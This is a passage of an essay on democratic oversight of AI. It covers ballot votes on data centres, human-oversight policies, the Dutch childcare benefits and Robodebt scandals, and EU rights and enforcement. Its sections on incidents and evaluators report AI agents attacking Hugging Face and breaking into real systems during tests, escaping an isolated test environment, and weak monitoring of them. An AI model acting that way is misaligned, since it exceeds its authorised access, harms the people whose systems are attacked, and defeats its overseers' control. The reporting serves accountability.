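Judgements about values may also outlast a particular model. At the forum on AI glasses, 85.5% of participants wanted to control when the glasses record, and 82.6% still wanted this when asked to imagine a world ten years from now in which such glasses are common. Advice about a particular product or technical rule would go out of date sooner. The Belgian organisers steered the panel away from technical details for this reason, but this made its advice so general that it is hard to tell whether anyone has followed it.

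### What voters decided about data centres

Elections are blunter than mini-publics, but they can bind governments. On the day of the US midterm elections, 3 November 2026, some voters also decided local measures on restricting data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the technology industry won in only one place, Harwood, North Dakota. Overall, 77% of voters rejected data centre development.

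Citizens had started more than half of the measures, so they chose the question as well as the answer. No mini-public on AI has had that much control over its agenda or its result.

The measures varied in force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on power use and votes on land use, but also advisory questions. A local ban can block a data center, though the company may build it in another town.

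The results are weak evidence of how people want AI to behave. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity costs and local control, and Mahoney adds that they were angry about pollution. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could have voted against a data centre because of her electricity bill, and someone who fears AI could have voted for one because it would bring jobs. A vote for a member of Congress is even harder to interpret, because the candidate also takes positions on issues other than AI.

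Still, laypeople were well equipped to make this decision. Residents know what they pay for electricity and what they want built near their homes, and they will live with the result. They also knew there was something to vote on, because a data centre is hard to hide. By contrast, voters might not find out if a company changed the rules its agent follows when accepting a fee.

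## What must the public be able to see, contest and stop?

Governments use AI that is much harder to notice than a data centre. An agency's software may pick out benefit claims for investigation or estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Lawmakers usually try to make such systems safe by requiring an official to check the results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that require or recommend such checks. Green found that people often can't carry out the checks as described, and that requiring them then makes flawed systems look acceptable.

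### Why adding an official is not enough

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get round such a rule by having an official click through every result. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, but officials often use it badly. London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk assessment software, often to detain people it recommended releasing. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input but don't define it precisely.

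This fits the experiments on automation bias, though there are exceptions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of their software's errors. An agency therefore has to find out whether its own officials catch mistakes, but none of the policies Green reviewed required agencies to test this before using a system.

Human oversight can also shield the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software's suppliers and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that those who supplied and adopted such an inaccurate tool are more responsible than the officers who used it.

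Courts have relied on the same safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because if the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

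### Approval before use

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency must first show that the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For the rest, the right role for the algorithm depends on how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests.

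| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm also needs evidence that doing so improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with laypeople, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. After launch, the agency must keep monitoring the officials, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

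The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes using the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency must invite and respond to public comments.

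Laux (2023) also looks to institutions in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, but focuses on the overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies already plan for officeholders who fail, and Laux borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that this built-in distrust makes trust in government reasonable.

Laux sets out six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In a benefits office, they could mean that permission to use a fraud model expires after two years, that more than one person decides whether to stop a family's payments, and that a court can review the decision.

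*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) adds that overseers depend on other people. A caseworker learns to recognise a bad decision partly by arguing with colleagues, and a confident risk score may make that conversation seem unnecessary. Banks also stresses caseworkers' relationships with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. This is a theory, and no trial shows how much these relationships improve oversight. But it identifies people left out by a rule that covers only the official using the system, including those who are first to know when something has gone wrong.

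### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority works out the final amount after the end of the year. In 2013, after news that a gang had used Bulgarian citizens to claim benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded tougher checks. The authority began using a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and sent the riskiest ones to an official. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The official reviewing an application therefore could not tell whether its score was justified.

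The authority also read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own share might have to return the whole €12,000. If officials decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused her an affordable payment plan. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents in this way, and some lost their homes.

A fairer model would not have prevented all of this. Many cases began when officials investigated everyone who used a particular childminding agency, without using a risk score. The all-or-nothing rule then turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Someone who inspected only the software would have found the discrimination but missed this rule, which caused much of the harm.

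The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed a pattern in 2014, when the tax authority stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used her husband's childminding agency. Each parent knew about her own case, but González Pérez could compare their cases. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her memo did not become public until 2020. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 about 232 families. The Ombudsman could recommend compensation but not order it.

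Parents could not see their risk scores, and some who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Members of parliament received incomplete answers. Judges saw one family's case at a time, and the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years.

Ending the practice took pressure from several directions. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL uncovered documents, and MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and allowed repayments in proportion to the mistake. The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry that December blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The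 government resigned in January 2021, almost seven years after González Pérez noticed the pattern.

Green's proposal might have helped, because an agency that had to test its model and publish the inputs would have struggled to defend using nationality. But a vote alone might not have stopped the system in 2013, when parliament wanted a crackdown. If permission had expired, politicians would have had another chance to decide after families had been harmed.

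Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, relied on simple averaging rather than sophisticated AI. The government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with their benefit records. Suppose a woman earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average income would be A$650 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$650 in every fortnight on benefits, and she would have to prove that she owed nothing.

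Australia's Robodebt scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people. Volunteers collected their stories online, and from 2017 some people won before a tribunal. The department running the scheme didn't appeal, and the rulings were not published, so other people's debts stood. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. For over two years, the right to contest a decision had helped some individuals but had not stopped the scheme.

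### Seeing: registers, incidents and outside evaluators

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that an authority uses, with their purposes and sometimes their data and safeguards. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. A good entry for the childcare model would have listed nationality among its inputs but would not have revealed the all-or-nothing rule. A register also leaves out anything that agencies don't submit.

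The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems, and public authorities must add the ones they use. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section closed to the public, even though people have especially little power to refuse these uses. The duty to register systems will have little effect before December 2027, when the rules for most high-risk uses begin. The database also won't help the florist investigate her agent, because cancelling internet contracts is not a high-risk use.

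A register describes what a system is meant to do, so the public also needs to hear when it does something else. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge that without a description of each.

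Companies may also fail to find their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It discovered the fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so outside scrutiny helped before the evaluators had read the material. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

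METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The review came out in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

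METR's reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication. But METR relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so it could not test whether the company had left something out.

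METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the agreement allowed METR to say so, readers could see that important evidence was missing, though they still had to take METR's word for what it implied. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. Without such statements, readers could not tell these two situations apart.

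*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has shown that it will disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. The objection about revocable authority is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that depends on an invitation can't compel a company to keep inviting it.

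Another objection, from Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled rules for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as there are for auditing a company's books. One evaluator's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement. If the evidence is public, other researchers can dispute that judgement and improve the methods.

### Contesting: which rights people have in the EU, and when

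Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know that a machine was involved, get an explanation and reach somebody who can change the result. EU law provides for all of this in some cases, but the rights come from different laws and start at different times.

| Right | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| To learn the logic behind a fully automated decision and ask a human to review it | People whom the decision affects legally or in a similarly significant way | Since 25 May 2018 |
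| To complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect one | Since 2 August 2026 |
| To be told that a high-risk system makes or assists a decision | People subject to decisions in areas such as recruitment and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| To receive an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | People who believe that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | In force since 2 August 2026, but probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |

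Lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the right in the last row. Until those rules apply, a person may struggle to show that the right covers her case.

The oldest right, in the General Data Protection Regulation, has the weakness that Green criticised. An agency can argue that a decision is not fully automated if an official makes the final decision, even carelessly. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

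In February 2025 the court also made explanations more useful. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her as a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles behind the result, including how her data had affected it, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An explanation like this could help a layperson find an error, such as a wrong income figure, even if she doesn't understand the scoring model.

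A complaint under the AI Act is easier to make because the complainant need not be a victim. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant a remedy. People who need their money back must usually go to court, which takes time and legal help. Green argues more broadly that such remedies burden people who have already been harmed and may not know their rights.

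Robodebt shows why a successful challenge should lead someone to examine similar cases. Since August 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. These actions could suit people who have each lost too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. To recover the florist's €180, an organisation would first have to show that the agent's maker broke the Act or another consumer law, since a missed clause does not by itself breach the AI Act.

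### Stopping: regulators and courts

The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

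These powers answer Gyges's main objection to voluntary evaluation, because the company can't withdraw them. They have gaps, though. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, so it is arguable whether the exemption applies. The Act also gives companies that build products on another provider's model an explicit right to complain to the Commission about that provider, but it gives ordinary users no equivalent right.

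On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices. It also wants the company to give up any profits from practices the state considers risky, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

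The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

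No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also points to stronger safeguards and to the technical report and separate independent report it has published. Similar problems at other laboratories are a reason to regulate them too, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safety.

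The case also shows how much a regulator depends on information from the company it is investigating. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Unlike METR, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and investigators still need the expertise to know which records to ask for.

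Regulators can find it hard to be both expert and independent. The people who best understand the most advanced models often work, or used to work, for the companies that make them, which usually pay more than a regulator can. A regulator may miss what matters if it hires none of these people, but hiring only from the industry may lead it to share the industry's assumptions. The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent and to have enough skilled staff, and it provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to dangerous models. But the office that enforces the rules on general-purpose models is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry. Ministers and officials can come under pressure to be lenient with a company they hope will invest.

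### The case against wide disclosure

Publishing everything would be a mistake. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help an attacker repeat it. Benefit agencies similarly argue that claimants who know what raises their fraud score will change their answers.

The second worry, that disclosure helps people game a system, is often overstated, because people can't easily change many of the characteristics that such models use. Rotterdam gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* the model it had used to pick welfare recipients for investigation, along with its training data. The journalists reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. Few claimants could have changed these characteristics to lower their scores, but voters could object to the city using them. If a system has a real security flaw,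 the company can tell the regulator at once and the public after fixing it.

Trade secrets raise a harder problem. Anthropic said that it redacted METR's November assessment to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping that information secret serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it also serves safety if faster development leaves less time to make models safe. However, a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and Anthropic decided what to remove.

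The Austrian credit case offers a better procedure. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. A regulator could settle disputes over redacted safety reports in the same way. The regulator, rather than the company, would then decide what stays secret from citizens.

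Disclosure also costs money, and public approval takes time. A small town can't run two rounds of experiments before it buys software to schedule rubbish collection, so Green would reserve the full process for high-stakes decisions. For those, failure may cost far more than the tests. The Dutch government, for example, has spent billions of euros compensating parents and running the compensation scheme.

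Disclosure can also hurt honest companies. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and reports four break-ins may look worse than one that never searches. If reporting is voluntary, this gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by setting one definition of an incident for all companies, requiring them to search their records, and penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself.
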